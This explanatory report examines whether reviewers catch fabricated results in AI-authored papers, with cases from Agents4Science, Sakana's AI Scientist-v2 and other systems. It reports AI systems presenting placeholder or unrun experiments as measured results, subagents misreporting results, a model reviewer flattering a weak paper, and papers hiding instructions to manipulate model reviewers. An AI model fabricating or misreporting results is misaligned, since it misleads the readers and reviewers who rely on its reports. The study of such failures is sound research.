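# Whether Peer Reviewers Catch Fabricated Results in AI-Authored Papers

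## What a reviewer can and cannot see in a paper

In peer review, other researchers judge a scientific paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Since 2025, reviewers have also judged AI-authored papers, in which an AI system did most of the research and writing, with or without human co-authors. Some of these papers report results that their own code contradicts. One is submission 220 to Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025 that required every paper to have an AI system as its main author.

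*Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025), submission 220, presents BiCA, a method in which an AI agent and a human partner learn to adapt to each other, and tests it on a navigation game with a simulated human. The agent moves through an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles and sees only the 3 × 3 patch around it, while the simulated human sees the whole map and sends short messages. The paper defines the success rate as the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal within 80 steps. The main table reports a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% for BiCA, against 70.3 ± 5.7% for a baseline in which only the AI adapts.

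A reader would find little to object to in that table. The gain of 15.2 points is 21.6% of the baseline, as listed. The table lists Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread) as 2.97, and recalculating it from the rounded figures gives 2.96.

*FABSCORE*, an audit by Chen, Zhao and colleagues that compares papers with their code, found that the evaluation script instead sets a base success rate of 0.85 and adds random noise, without using data from any episode. Suppose the noise has the spread given in the table, and the script draws once for each of the five seeds (starting values for the random-number generator) that the audited paper lists for its main experiments. The average of the five draws would then land within two points of 85% about two times in three, so a result of 85.5% would be unsurprising.

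An execution log records what ran and what it returned. For a real evaluation, it would list each episode's seed, number of steps and whether the agent reached the goal, so a reader could recalculate the 85.5%. A full log of this script could contain only random draws. But a log helps only if it records each episode, because a file with just the script's final average would still match the table.

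### What counts as a fabricated result

A fabricated result is a reported result that the data, code or runs behind the paper did not produce. "Result" here means a number together with what the paper claims it measures. The definition needs the second part to cover submission 220, whose script did generate the reported number. The paper calls that number a share of episodes, but no run produced such a share.

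The definition leaves out intent because code rarely shows why a placeholder is there, and a reader who relies on the number is equally misled whether or not the placeholder was meant to deceive. With AI systems, there may be no plan to deceive anyone. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an account of four attempts at autonomous research, describes models that reported success on degenerate output, such as an error of exactly zero or a dummy reward signal, and systems that kept simplifying an experiment when they hit technical trouble. A human co-author who never opens the code can pass on such results in good faith.

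An honest error differs from a fabrication in that the experiment took place, but a mistake in it made the number wrong. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for submission 213, a paper on investment decisions for office buildings, reports a bug in the code that evaluates the trained model. If the authors ran that code and reported its output, their number may be wrong, but it came from the experiment. The distinction is not always clear, though. Chen and colleagues count any mismatch between the described method and the code as a fabrication, including bugs and wrong formulas, so their figures cover some cases that a reader with a narrower definition of fabrication would call errors.

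Selective reporting involves real numbers too. If someone runs an experiment ten times and publishes only the best run, the published value is real but misleading. An invented reference, finally, is a citation to a work that does not exist, and a search can detect it without any code. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen et al., 2025) describes an automated web search for every cited title, which flagged no references in 111 of the 253 complete submissions. The search did not test whether the results in those papers were real.

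### How a paper gets through review

Authors submit a manuscript, often with code or data attached. The organisers first reject incomplete or off-topic papers without sending them to reviewers, which is called desk rejection. Reviewers read the remaining papers, write comments and give scores. At many conferences, the authors may then reply before a committee decides which papers to accept.

Agents4Science followed most of this pattern, but used language models as reviewers. It received 315 submissions and desk-rejected 62 as incomplete. Three model reviewers (language models that the organisers prompted to review and score a paper) then rated each of the other 253. The scale ran from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), according to Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* (2025). The 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more went on to a human expert, who did not see the model reviews, and the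 organisers accepted 48 after weighing both kinds of review. Bianchi and colleagues do not mention any replies from authors to the reviews. The decisions came 20 days after the deadline, on 5 October, according to Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025).

Agents4Science (2025) lists *Co-Alignment* (submission 220) among its 48 accepted papers, but not among its spotlights. If the organisers followed their procedure, the three models gave the paper an average score of at least 4.0 and a human expert also read it.

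Passing review means more at some venues than at others. The main track of a large machine-learning conference is the field's chief place to publish, and it rejects most submissions. A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to such a conference, usually on one theme. It tends to accept a larger share of papers, welcome early or negative findings and ask less of its reviewers. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues describe a paper that passed review at a workshop, and they present it as the first entirely AI-generated paper to pass peer review.

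At either kind of venue, reviewers are rarely required to run code. One review form from NeurIPS, among the largest machine-learning conferences, has fields for a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions, soundness, presentation, contribution, an overall rating and the reviewer's confidence. No field is for recording whether the reviewer opened or ran the code. Reviewers are mostly unpaid and have several papers to read, and an experiment can take days of computing. So even when authors upload their code, logs and data, the process is usually close to paper-only review, in which the reviewer sees only the manuscript.

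### What the manuscript alone allows

A careful reader can still check a fair amount from the manuscript, and submission 220 is a good test case. Li and Song's preprint is dated 16 September 2025, a day after the conference's deadline. Its main table and section numbering match what Chen and colleagues cite from the submission, so the reviewers probably had this text or one close to it.

Contradictions are the easiest thing to look for. One page after the main table, Li and Song show an ablation study, in which they change one part or setting of the method at a time and measure again. The full method supposedly succeeds in 85.5% of episodes, but in the chart the 15 variants succeed in only 0 to 18.8%, even though they include both a higher and a lower setting of the same quantity. Shorter training for the variants could explain this, but the paper mentions none. The chart also disagrees with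 the appendix table that should hold the same data. The variant with a larger hidden layer has a success rate of 18.8% in the chart and 9.4% in the table.

Spotting impossible arithmetic takes a little more work. According to the appendix, the ablation used 100 episodes for each of five seeds. A success rate over 500 episodes must be a multiple of 0.2%, but the rates in the appendix table are 3.13%, 6.25%, 9.38%, 12.50% and 15.63%. These match 1/32 through 5/32, so they could come from 32 episodes. The ablation numbers may therefore come from real episodes, though far fewer than the paper states, which would make them better evidence about BiCA than the headline result.

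An unusually large effect can also make a reviewer suspicious. A Cohen's d of 0.8 is conventionally considered large, and the four rows of the main table have absolute values between 2.49 and 4.21. Effect size is a weak check here, though, because repeated runs of a simulation can vary much less than people do, and a smaller spread makes d larger.

The abstract also claims that the protocols which emerged in training beat handcrafted ones by 84% and that robustness improved by 23%, but neither comparison appears in any table or results passage.

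None of this proves fabrication. A reviewer with only the manuscript could have concluded that the headline result and the ablation conflict, and could have asked why. Someone had to open the script to learn that the 85.5% came from a constant and a random-number generator. The manuscript gave grounds for suspicion only because it was carelessly put together. If the ablation numbers had come from the same kind of generator, with base rates of 0.7 or 0.8, there would have been no conflict and the paper would have looked better.

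### What code, logs and re-execution add

A manuscript leaves out much of what produced its numbers. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) lists training samples, seeds, preprocessing conventions and plotting rules among the details that paper materials may omit. It also notes that reproducibility taxonomies rank a paper alone below a runnable package.

Code shows whether the described procedure exists. A code audit checks a paper's claims against its code and stored outputs, with or without running the code, and Agents4Science published automated audits of its submissions. Its *Code Audit Report* on submission 77, a spotlight paper about how badly vision-language models read fragmented text, found that the uploaded code only makes the test images and has no part that queries a model, collects answers or computes accuracy. This leaves a gap in the evidence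 but does not prove fabrication, because the authors may have run an evaluation that they did not upload. Submission 220 is a stronger case because its uploaded evaluation code does something other than what the paper describes.

Stored outputs and logs connect the code to the numbers in the paper. For submission 157, Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* found an output table that matches the paper exactly, including its counts of 7,271 conversation turns and 1,082,182 words. Such a match rules out numbers that someone changed or made up while writing the text, but it doesn't show how the stored file was produced. A reviewer has to check the code for that. Logs of every run, including the failed ones, can also expose selective reporting, which usually isn't visible in the manuscript or the code.

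Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 197 describes the opposite gap, code without outputs. (The year must be a mistake, since the conference took place in 2025.) The code looked complete and able to produce results, but the experimental data were missing, and running it again would require paid access to a company's model.

Re-execution means running a paper's code again to see whether it gives the reported result. It settles cases that reading cannot, for instance when no log survives or the code is too tangled to follow. Cost, access and chance limit it, since even a genuine experiment with random elements will not return exactly the same number twice. It also tests only whether the code yields the number, so a checker still has to read the code to establish whether it performs the experiment. Anyone who reran submission 220's script, for example, would get a success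 rate near 85% and, looking only at the output, would count the result as reproduced.

### How to count what reviewers miss

Studies use several measures that are easy to confuse. Suppose 20 papers report ten results each, 200 in all. Five papers contain fabricated results: ten in one paper, and four, three, two and one in the others. An audit finds 16 of these 20 fabrications, and reviewers had questioned four of the 16. In a separate test, a checker classifies whole papers as faulty or not.

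| Measure | In the example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-level rate | 20 of 200 results are fabricated | 10% |
| Paper-level rate | 5 of 20 papers have at least one fabricated result | 25% |
| Coverage | Reviews questioned 4 of the 16 fabrications that the audit found | 25% |
| True-positive rate | The checker flags 4 of the 5 faulty papers | 80% |
| False-positive rate | The checker flags 3 of the 15 sound papers | 20% |

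The claim-level and paper-level rates can differ widely, because one bad script may invalidate every number in a paper, while the paper counts only once in the paper-level rate. In the example, one paper contains half of all the fabrications.

Coverage depends on the audit as much as on the reviews, because it excludes the four fabrications that the audit missed. If those are subtle, reviewers probably missed them too, so the true share is lower than 25%. Coverage is also a generous measure because it counts a request for more evidence behind a number as calling that number into question, even though the reviewer may not have suspected that nobody measured it.

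A true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate, since a checker that flags every paper catches every faulty one. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many of the papers are faulty. In the example, three of the checker's seven flags are wrong. If only one paper in 20 were faulty, the same checker would flag on average 0.8 faulty papers and 3.8 sound ones in every 20, so more than four in five of its flags would be wrong. Measuring either rate requires knowing which papers are faulty, and nobody knows this completely for real submissions. Experimenters therefore use planted errors, which are flaws they put into a paper themselves.

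All of these measures concern detection, which is separate from acceptance. Acceptance is a decision about a whole paper, and reviewers can accept a paper despite doubting one of its results. At Agents4Science, scores of 2, 5 and 5 average 4.0, so one model reviewer could have doubted a central number and given the paper a 2, and the paper would still have gone to the human expert, who would not have known of the doubt. Reviewers may also reject a paper as dull or badly written without suspecting that its main table is invented. The acceptance of submission 220 therefore doesn't show whether any reviewer questioned the 85.5%, and only the text of the reviews can settle that. For the same reason, a count of accepted papers with fabricated results measures how often such papers get in, but it is a poor guide to how much reviewers noticed.

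## Case reports: AI-written papers sent to human reviewers

The fullest public record of an AI-authored paper in human review comes from Sakana AI, a Japanese company that developed The AI Scientist-v2 with several universities. The system takes a broad topic, proposes an idea, writes and runs the code, plots the results and writes the paper. In early 2025, Yamada and colleagues sent three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative results, so a paper could be accepted even if its method had failed.

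### The workshop experiment

The organisers had agreed to the experiment. They told reviewers that some submissions might be AI-generated, so these reviewers had more reason than most to be suspicious. Reviewers could decline such papers, but the organisers did not tell them which papers were AI-generated. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the three papers were among 43 submissions.

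One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions and above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, which the other two papers did not reach.

The team, the organisers and the ICLR leadership had agreed beforehand to withdraw any paper that succeeded, because researchers had not settled whether such work belongs in the scientific record. The organisers therefore skipped the meta-review, in which they weigh the reviews and make the final decision. Sakana AI concedes that a meta-review could in theory have rejected the paper, while Yamada and colleagues write that the workshop would have accepted it if a human had written it. In its summary of the final account, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026, Sakana AI again bases the claim on the scores, which it says were higher than those of 55% of the human-authored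 papers.

Sakana AI puts the acceptance rate at 60–70% for workshops of this kind, against 20–30% for the main track of a top conference. At the workshop rate, three average submissions would yield about two acceptances, with about a 95% chance of at least one. The AI-written papers did slightly worse, with one acceptance in three, though nobody had previously shown that a paper without human-written text or code could be accepted at such a workshop.

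The system generated about 40 ideas, and the team picked three. The team then ran the system several times on each of the three, read the resulting manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea. According to Yamada and colleagues, nobody edited the code, results or text of these papers.

### What reviewers missed in the paper that passed

The successful paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. It describes an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, trained to work out sums such as "3+4". The training penalised large changes in the network's internal state between one symbol and the next. This penalty was meant to help the network with new expressions, but the paper reports that it did not.

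Two of the three reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews. One gave a 7 and liked the idea and the comparisons, but wanted more intuition for why the penalty should help and a test on other types of network. The other gave a 6, asked for a wider range of tasks, and chose a confidence of 2, which on the workshop's form means the reviewer quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper. Neither reviewer mentioned a factual error.

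The team's own reading, which included the code, turned up many. These are the main ones:

| Fault | Could the manuscript alone show it? | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| The paper credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 original | Yes, to a reader who knows the field | Wrong citation |
| The text gives a baseline accuracy of 84%, but the figure it points to stops near 40% | Yes | Probably a cut-off plot, since another figure shows about 84% |
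| The text calls a variant with an attention layer similar to the baseline, but the figure shows it far ahead, at 100% | Yes | Real result, wrong conclusion |
| The formula penalises changes in the hidden state, but the code penalises changes in the embeddings | Hardly | Real runs of a different method |
| The appendix lists penalty weights of 0.3 and 0.7, but the code used 0.01 instead | Hardly | False description of the settings |
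| The text calls the test expressions unseen, but many were in the training data | In part, by counting | Flawed experiment |

The mix-up over the penalty shows how a wrong description can get past a reviewer. An LSTM's hidden state is the running memory it carries from symbol to symbol, whereas embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent the symbols before the LSTM processes them. The reviewer who gave the 7 summarised the method as a penalty on the hidden state and asked why constraining that state should help. The question was sensible, but nobody had run an experiment that penalised the hidden state.

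The same reviewer objected that the paper tested only LSTMs and asked whether attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, would do better. The appendix includes such a test, with a figure that contradicts the text beside it. The reviewer apparently either didn't read the appendix or didn't read it closely.

The overlap between training and test data is the most serious fault, because the paper is about expressions that the network has not seen. The manuscript describes 1,000 random training expressions and 200 unseen test expressions. Yamada and colleagues regenerated the data ten times and reported an overlap of about 57%, but the code they print implies a much higher figure. The code draws two numbers from 1 to 9 and either addition or multiplication, so only 81 × 2 = 162 expressions are possible. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss a given expression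 is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2%, so nearly every test expression should also be in the training data. The 57% probably comes from counting repeated expressions only once, because 200 draws from 162 possibilities give about 115 different expressions, which is roughly 57% of 200.

If the main experiments used this code, they could hardly test generalisation, and the negative result is weak evidence about the penalty. A reviewer could have suspected this without the code. Single digits and four operators allow at most 400 expressions, and 1,000 random draws would leave only about 30 of them unseen, far short of 200. But the manuscript also mentions longer expressions, which would enlarge the pool, so a reviewer could have questioned the authors about the count but not drawn a firm conclusion from it.

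The team's check found no fabricated result in this paper. When the team reran the attention comparison, it got 100% for the variant and 85% for the baseline, so those numbers came from real runs. Under Chen and colleagues' broader definition, the penalty and the test set would probably count as fabrications. Despite knowing of these faults, the Sakana team rated the paper a borderline accept for the workshop, though not for the main conference. Reviewers with access to the code might have accepted it too.

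### The invented result in a rejected paper

One of the two rejected papers contained a clear fabrication. The paper studies how wrong labels in training data affect calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It reports that temperature scaling, a method that rescales a model's confidence after training, slightly reduced calibration error. The code defines a temperature-scaling component but never uses it. Yamada and colleagues suspect that the system, which could read its earlier plans while writing, mistook a planned experiment for a finished one.

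One reviewer questioned this result, remarking that the paper mentions temperature scaling without making its effect clear. The team also noticed the gap in the manuscript, then confirmed it in the code. The claim was easy to doubt because the paper gave no number for it and placed it next to a figure that shows something else.

Both published reviews gave the paper a 3, a clear rejection, and the reviewer who raised the doubt about temperature scaling mainly complained that the paper looked unfinished, with unreadable figures and question marks where references should be. Neither review mentions that the text gives a calibration error of up to 0.35 while the figure peaks at about 0.24, a contradiction visible in the paper itself. The reviewers would have needed the code to see that training ran for 20 or 30 passes through the data instead of the 100 the paper reports.

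The other rejected paper, on recognising crop pests in photographs, claims to examine "multi-dataset training". The system had written code to train one model on several datasets, but that code failed, and the code used for the paper trains a separate model on each. A reviewer who gave the paper a 3 questioned what training on several datasets meant, since they have different numbers of classes. Another reviewer, who gave it a 7, accepted the claim. The paper also describes a dataset of 25,126 images, although the experiments used about 2,500. The team itself had downloaded the images and kept only a tenth of them to save time, which no reviewer could have known.

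The accuracies in the pest paper are real measurements, but the text presents them as evidence about a kind of training that did not take place. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found that mislabeled numbers are common in papers by AI agents. They checked 256 numerical claims from 18 such papers against the agents' files. Of the claims without proper support, about four in five used a number that was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Such numbers are hard to catch from the manuscript because they have the size and scatter of real data.

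### Zochi and Carl

In May 2025, the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its AI system Zochi for the main proceedings. The paper presents an automated method for getting language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that people helped with the manuscript, an internal review and the replies to reviewers, so the acceptance is weak evidence of how reviewers would have received the system's unaided work. An internal review could have removed faulty numbers before submission, but their entry on Zochi does not cover whether anyone checked the results against the code or whether the code was public.

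Autoscience, another company, presented its system Carl in early 2025 as the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research. Sakana AI describes a rival effort, probably Carl, without naming it. In that account, people wrote the related-work section, polished the language and corrected the citations and formatting. The reviewers on average recommended rejection, but ICLR's Tiny Papers track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted the papers anyway. Sakana AI was competing for the same "first", so it had a motive to play down its rival. If the account is right, Carl's acceptances reflect the track's policy more than reviewers' failure to notice problems. Sakana AI does not mention any human check of the results or discuss the code.

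The AI Scientist-v2 is easier to examine because its makers published the code, all three papers and their own criticisms. Team members read many generated papers and checked code while choosing what to submit. Neither the technical report nor the announcement gives a date for the detailed code review, so it is unclear whether the team knew about the overlapping data when it submitted the paper.

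### Judges who had studied the same question

Kirgis and colleagues did not use blind review. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an AI agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors judge the result as they would a conference submission. The team ran two of these tests in 2026, using NeurIPS submissions. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing for experiments.

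For one paper, the agent had to find out whether a language model's personality breaks down into traits that researchers can control by changing the model's weights. For the other, it had to design a detector that warns when a model for tabular data is losing accuracy because the incoming data have changed. The judges gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, and both were confident in their scores.

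Unlike ordinary reviewers, these judges had spent months on the same question and had answered it with their own method, so they knew which ideas were obvious first attempts, which earlier work covered the same ground and how much evidence an answer needs. They also knew that an AI agent had written the paper. Knowing this could have made them harsher, and so could a preference for their own approach.

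Viet Nguyen, who judged the detector paper, objected most strongly to the agent inferring that no useful signal exists inside the model after trying a few and finding that none worked. Nguyen also found little that was new. The agent's own detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones (0.5 is chance), and the paper compared it with rival methods only on the artificial changes. David Africa, who judged the personality paper, thought that the traits were hand-picked, that one measure might be circular and that the choice of experiments was hard to understand. Both complained that the writing hid what the agent had done.

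Most of these objections could be made from the manuscript alone. During the project, each agent could send drafts to a model reviewer that saw only the PDF and a review form. Its reviews included many of the same points, such as the hand-picked traits and the general conclusion drawn from a few failed signals, but listed them among many minor complaints and usually recommended a weak reject. The authors' extra knowledge seems to have helped them more in judging which flaws were fatal than in finding them.

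Neither judge rejected a paper over an invented result, and the papers may not have contained any. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. They did find five cases in which subagents, to which the main agent delegated part of the work, had made up or misreported results. The main agent, which had been instructed to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft, so a judge who read only the finished paper could not have known about them.

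The study is small, and its researchers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. When they reran the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they found much the same weaknesses. The two rejections are good evidence that these papers were poor. But they don't show whether expert judges catch fabrications, because no judge is known to have reviewed a paper that contained one.

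### From single cases to rates

One success shows that an AI-authored paper can get past human reviewers, even with a badly flawed experiment at its centre. But three submissions are too few to estimate how often this happens. One success in three tries is statistically compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, and that range applies only to papers that the team had already picked as its best. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether at least one paper could pass, and left the success rate to later work.

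Developers also decide which attempts the public hears about. Kirgis and colleagues point out that generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Sakana AI reported its two rejections, but not how many manuscripts it had discarded before submission. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, the results implied that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

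Prior selection by humans matters even more for fabricated results, because someone who reads several manuscripts and submits the most coherent one will tend to drop those with obvious fabrications. Unselected output looks much worse. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 research problems, and only 21 of the 135 papers passed a language model's integrity check. The pass rate depends heavily on the judge, since a second model passed twice as many papers as the first in a sample of 30. No human reviewers were involved.

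To assess more than a handful of papers, Sakana AI uses a model reviewer, which it tested against thousands of real conference decisions. Sakana AI reports a balanced accuracy of 69% (the average of the model's accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones), which it considers comparable to human reviewers. This figure measures how well the model predicts human reviewers' decisions. If those reviewers overlook invented numbers, a model can match their decisions perfectly while overlooking the same numbers.

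Human reviewers are known to have read one clear fabrication in the Sakana experiment, the temperature-scaling claim, and one of them questioned it. One case is too few to estimate how often reviewers catch fabrications. A usable estimate needs the reviews and code for many papers that their makers did not hand-pick. Agents4Science, with 253 reviewed submissions, comes closer to that.

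## Agents4Science 2025: what model and human reviewers noticed

Agents4Science published all its submissions, including the rejected ones, with their reviews and scores. The organisers wrote in the conference's FAQ that they expected AI authors to make mistakes that AI reviewers would miss, and they asked readers to point these out afterwards.

### How the review worked

The three model reviewers, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, used the same prompt, based on the NeurIPS 2025 reviewing guidelines. Of the 253 complete submissions, 79 reached the average score of 4.0 needed for review by a human expert, who did not see the model reviews. The organisers accepted 48 submissions (19% of the 253).

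The average score decided which papers human experts reviewed, so one high score from a model could outweigh two low ones. For example, a 6 (strong accept) and two 3s (borderline reject) average 4.0. No human expert reviewed the 174 papers below the cutoff. Agents4Science held a single round of review to keep the workflow simple, so authors could not reply to reviews or explain where a number came from before the decision.

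Authors had to fill in two checklists. The first, adapted from NeurIPS, covered methods and ethics. In the second, they graded the AI's share of the work from A (at least 95% human) to D (at least 95% AI) at four stages: hypothesis, experiments, data analysis and writing. Bianchi and colleagues report that AI did most of the work at every stage in 56.7% of submissions, and at least 95% of it at every stage in 23.3%. Authors relied on AI more for analysis and writing than for hypotheses and experimental design. The invented temperature-scaling result in the Sakana experiment probably also arose during writing. The grades are self-reported, and Bianchi and colleagues describe no check on them.

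Agents4Science does not seem to have required code. The organisers ask in their FAQ that the AI do the coding, but neither the FAQ nor their report includes a request that authors upload the code. The public table of submissions has a column for code audits, with full audit reports only "if available", so some papers probably came without code. Bianchi and colleagues don't mention any reviewer, human or model, opening a paper's code, so reviewers at both stages apparently read only the papers.

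### The scores

| Model reviewer | Mean score (1 to 6) | Mean distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

All three models read the same papers under the same instructions, so the gap of almost two points between GPT-5 and Gemini comes from how strictly each model scores. Gemini gave a typical paper a score that would have sent it to a human expert, while GPT-5 gave it a score close to a plain reject.

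Gemini's scores differed from the experts' by 2.73 points on average, more than half of the 5-point maximum the scale allows. If Gemini never scored a paper below the expert, the experts' average for the 79 papers was at most 6 − 2.73 = 3.27, which is closer to borderline reject than to borderline accept. The organisers still accepted 61% of these papers.

GPT-5's and Claude's scores were closer to the experts' than Gemini's were, but a reviewer can have a small average distance without judging papers well. Suppose the experts had given equal numbers of 2s, 3s and 4s. A program that gave every paper a 3 without reading it would be off by 0.67 on average, less than GPT-5. A reviewer that always scored 2.73 points above the experts would have the same distance as Gemini but rank the papers in the same order they did. The distances also cover only papers that the models had collectively rated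 highly, so nobody knows how the experts would have scored the rest.

The models agreed moderately with one another. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.48, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. One model's scores therefore account for about 23% (0.48 squared) of the variation in another's.

Agreement with human scores is useful for deciding which papers deserve an expert's time. It shows that a model and the experts respond to some of the same qualities, such as clear writing or a sensible choice of experiments. It is weak evidence that a model can catch fabricated results, partly because the organisers repeatedly reworded the instructions to bring the models' scores on anonymised papers from ICLR 2022 and 2025 closer to the average human scores. Those human reviewers had mostly judged manuscripts too. If a model had marked a paper down for an invented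 number that the humans had missed, its score would have moved away from theirs, giving the organisers reason to change the instructions that led to the catch.

### What the reviewers caught

Bianchi and colleagues give examples of what reviewers noticed, but no count. The examples show which checks reviewers used, but not how often those checks worked.

Two of the catches came from comparing one part of a manuscript with another. All three models flagged a contradiction in a medical paper's main finding. The paper named the gene SV2A in one place and GRIN2A in another as the best prognostic biomarker, the best sign of how a disease will develop. In a different submission, one model flagged that R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a statistical model explains, was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in the table.

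This check requires only the manuscript and careful reading, which suits language models. But it finds a fabricated result only if that result conflicts with something else in the paper. It also can't show which of two conflicting numbers is wrong. The R² of 0.005 may have come from a real run and the other from an earlier draft, or the reverse, or the two may describe different, badly labelled analyses. The stored output would show which explanation is correct.

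The reviewers of the biomarker paper also objected to impossible numbers in the figure captions. Arithmetic can prove such numbers wrong without a second statement to compare them with, just as it can expose success rates that 500 episodes could not produce. However, it cannot detect an invented number that falls within the possible range.

The most telling disagreement was over a paper on making AI-generated text sound more human. Gemini called it groundbreaking and "technically flawless". The human expert found that the paper gave too little detail about its study of human writing styles and did not fully analyse all three datasets. The expert suspected the authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the positive results. Bianchi and colleagues treat Gemini's review as an example of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter.

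The expert compared the announced experiments with the reported ones. Of all the recorded catches, this one came closest to a check on which experiments were run. But unfinished experiments and cherry-picking both involve real numbers, and the expert would have needed a log of every run to tell them apart. If an AI system had filled the gaps with invented results, the expert would have had less to object to.

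Reviewers also commented on the value of the work. A model and a human both found a study of bus routes too stylised because it covered only two overlapping lines outside peak hours. Astrophysicist Risa Wechsler found the papers she reviewed for the conference technically correct but "neither interesting nor important", according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025). She also warned that technical skill can hide poor scientific judgment. If she worked from the manuscripts, as the procedure suggests, her assessment of technical correctness covers the methods and reasoning on the page, but not whether the numbers came from the experiments.

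The organisers also scanned every submission for hidden instructions to the model reviewers, a check that required no scientific judgment. They found attempts to manipulate the reviewers in two papers and accepted neither.

### References can be looked up, results cannot

The organisers' automated web search for cited works found no match for at least one reference in 142 of the 253 papers. For each of these, the system posted a notice on OpenReview, the site that hosted the reviews. It flagged nothing in the other 111 papers (44%).

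A flagged reference may still be real, because the search can fail to match a garbled title or an obscure source. Bianchi and colleagues give no error rate for the search. But in their checklists, authors also complained of invented references, and one wrote that a high proportion of the AI's references did not exist or were only loosely related to the topic.

An invented reference can look real. The computer scientist David Powers, commenting on the conference, recalled that AI systems had made up several papers that he and his colleagues might well have written. A search still exposes such a paper, because libraries, publishers and databases keep records of published work independently of the author. If a supposed journal article appears in none of them, it probably doesn't exist.

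A reported success rate of 85.5% is a claim about a run on the authors' computer. No public register lists such runs, and the only traces are files that the authors hold. An outsider might build a similar experiment and get 60%, but this would not show that the original run never took place, because the difference could come from other settings, another random seed or a misreading of the method.

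Reviewers can check some numbers against public sources, without the study's data or code. Science News reports that Min Min Fong, an economist whose team studied towing fees in San Francisco, found that the AI kept giving the wrong date for the city's policy change. She caught the mistake by checking the original source, which a reviewer could also have done. If the AI had invented the policy's effect instead, a reviewer would have needed the towing data and the analysis code to catch it.

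The conference's figure of 142 papers with suspect references does not show how many papers contained invented numbers. For example, when the developers of a University of Tokyo system inspected three of its papers, they found no citations of non-existent works but did find reports of experiments that nobody had run.

### Jr. AI Scientist: what the reviewers objected to

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, describe a system that works like a student who has just joined a laboratory. People give it one published paper with its source text and code. It looks for a weakness in the method, proposes a fix, and changes the code until the results beat the original paper's. It then runs ablations and writes a new paper. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does most of the programming and writing.

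The team had an earlier version of the system write three papers, each starting from a different published method, and submitted them to Agents4Science. Two of the methods, LoCoOp and GL-MCM, detect images that belong to none of the classes a model is meant to recognize. The third, Min-K%++, estimates whether a text was part of a language model's training data.

The conference rejected all three. The LoCoOp paper scored 3, 5 and 3, one point in total short of a human reader. The GL-MCM paper got three 3s, and the Min-K%++ paper a 2 and two 3s. By the conference's rules, only the models reviewed them. Miyai and colleagues condense the criticism into four weaknesses:

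- The new methods improved little on the originals.
- The ideas were only moderately new.
- The experiments were too few and included no comparison with methods other than the original.
- The papers gave little theoretical reason why the changes should work.

The team accepts all four weaknesses. It attributes the last to the system's design, which keeps editing code until a score rises but has no step for finding out why, so some of the improvements may be due to luck. All four weaknesses are visible in what the papers include or leave out, so a reviewer can raise them without doubting any of the reported numbers.

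In the full reviews, one reviewer found errors in the formulas of the Min-K%++ paper, and two noticed that it applied its main idea to only one of the two language models it compared. A reviewer of the GL-MCM paper pointed out that the paper claims consistent improvements, but its table shows a decline by one measure on one dataset. Several reviewers complained that single runs without error bars made the small gains hard to trust.

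Only one of the nine reviews cites AI authorship as a reason to doubt the experiments. The reviewer wrote that the AI-generated nature of the LoCoOp paper "raises questions about the validity of experimental claims", but did not point to a specific number. That doubt applied to every paper at the conference, so it could not help distinguish invented results from real ones. The same review praises the paper's thorough ablation studies, and another calls them strong.

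### What the developers found in their own drafts

The team then compared three newer papers, written by an improved version of the system, with their code and result files, a check the reviewers had not made on the earlier papers. Miyai and colleagues say that the conference's criticisms mostly apply to the newer papers as well, but the texts differ. The new Min-K%++ paper proposes a different method. The new LoCoOp paper keeps the old idea but reports a gain of 2.1 points in AUROC, a measure of how well a detector separates two groups, while the version the reviewers saw reported a gain of 0.6. The inspection therefore cannot show which fabrications the conference's reviewers missed, or be used to calculate coverage.

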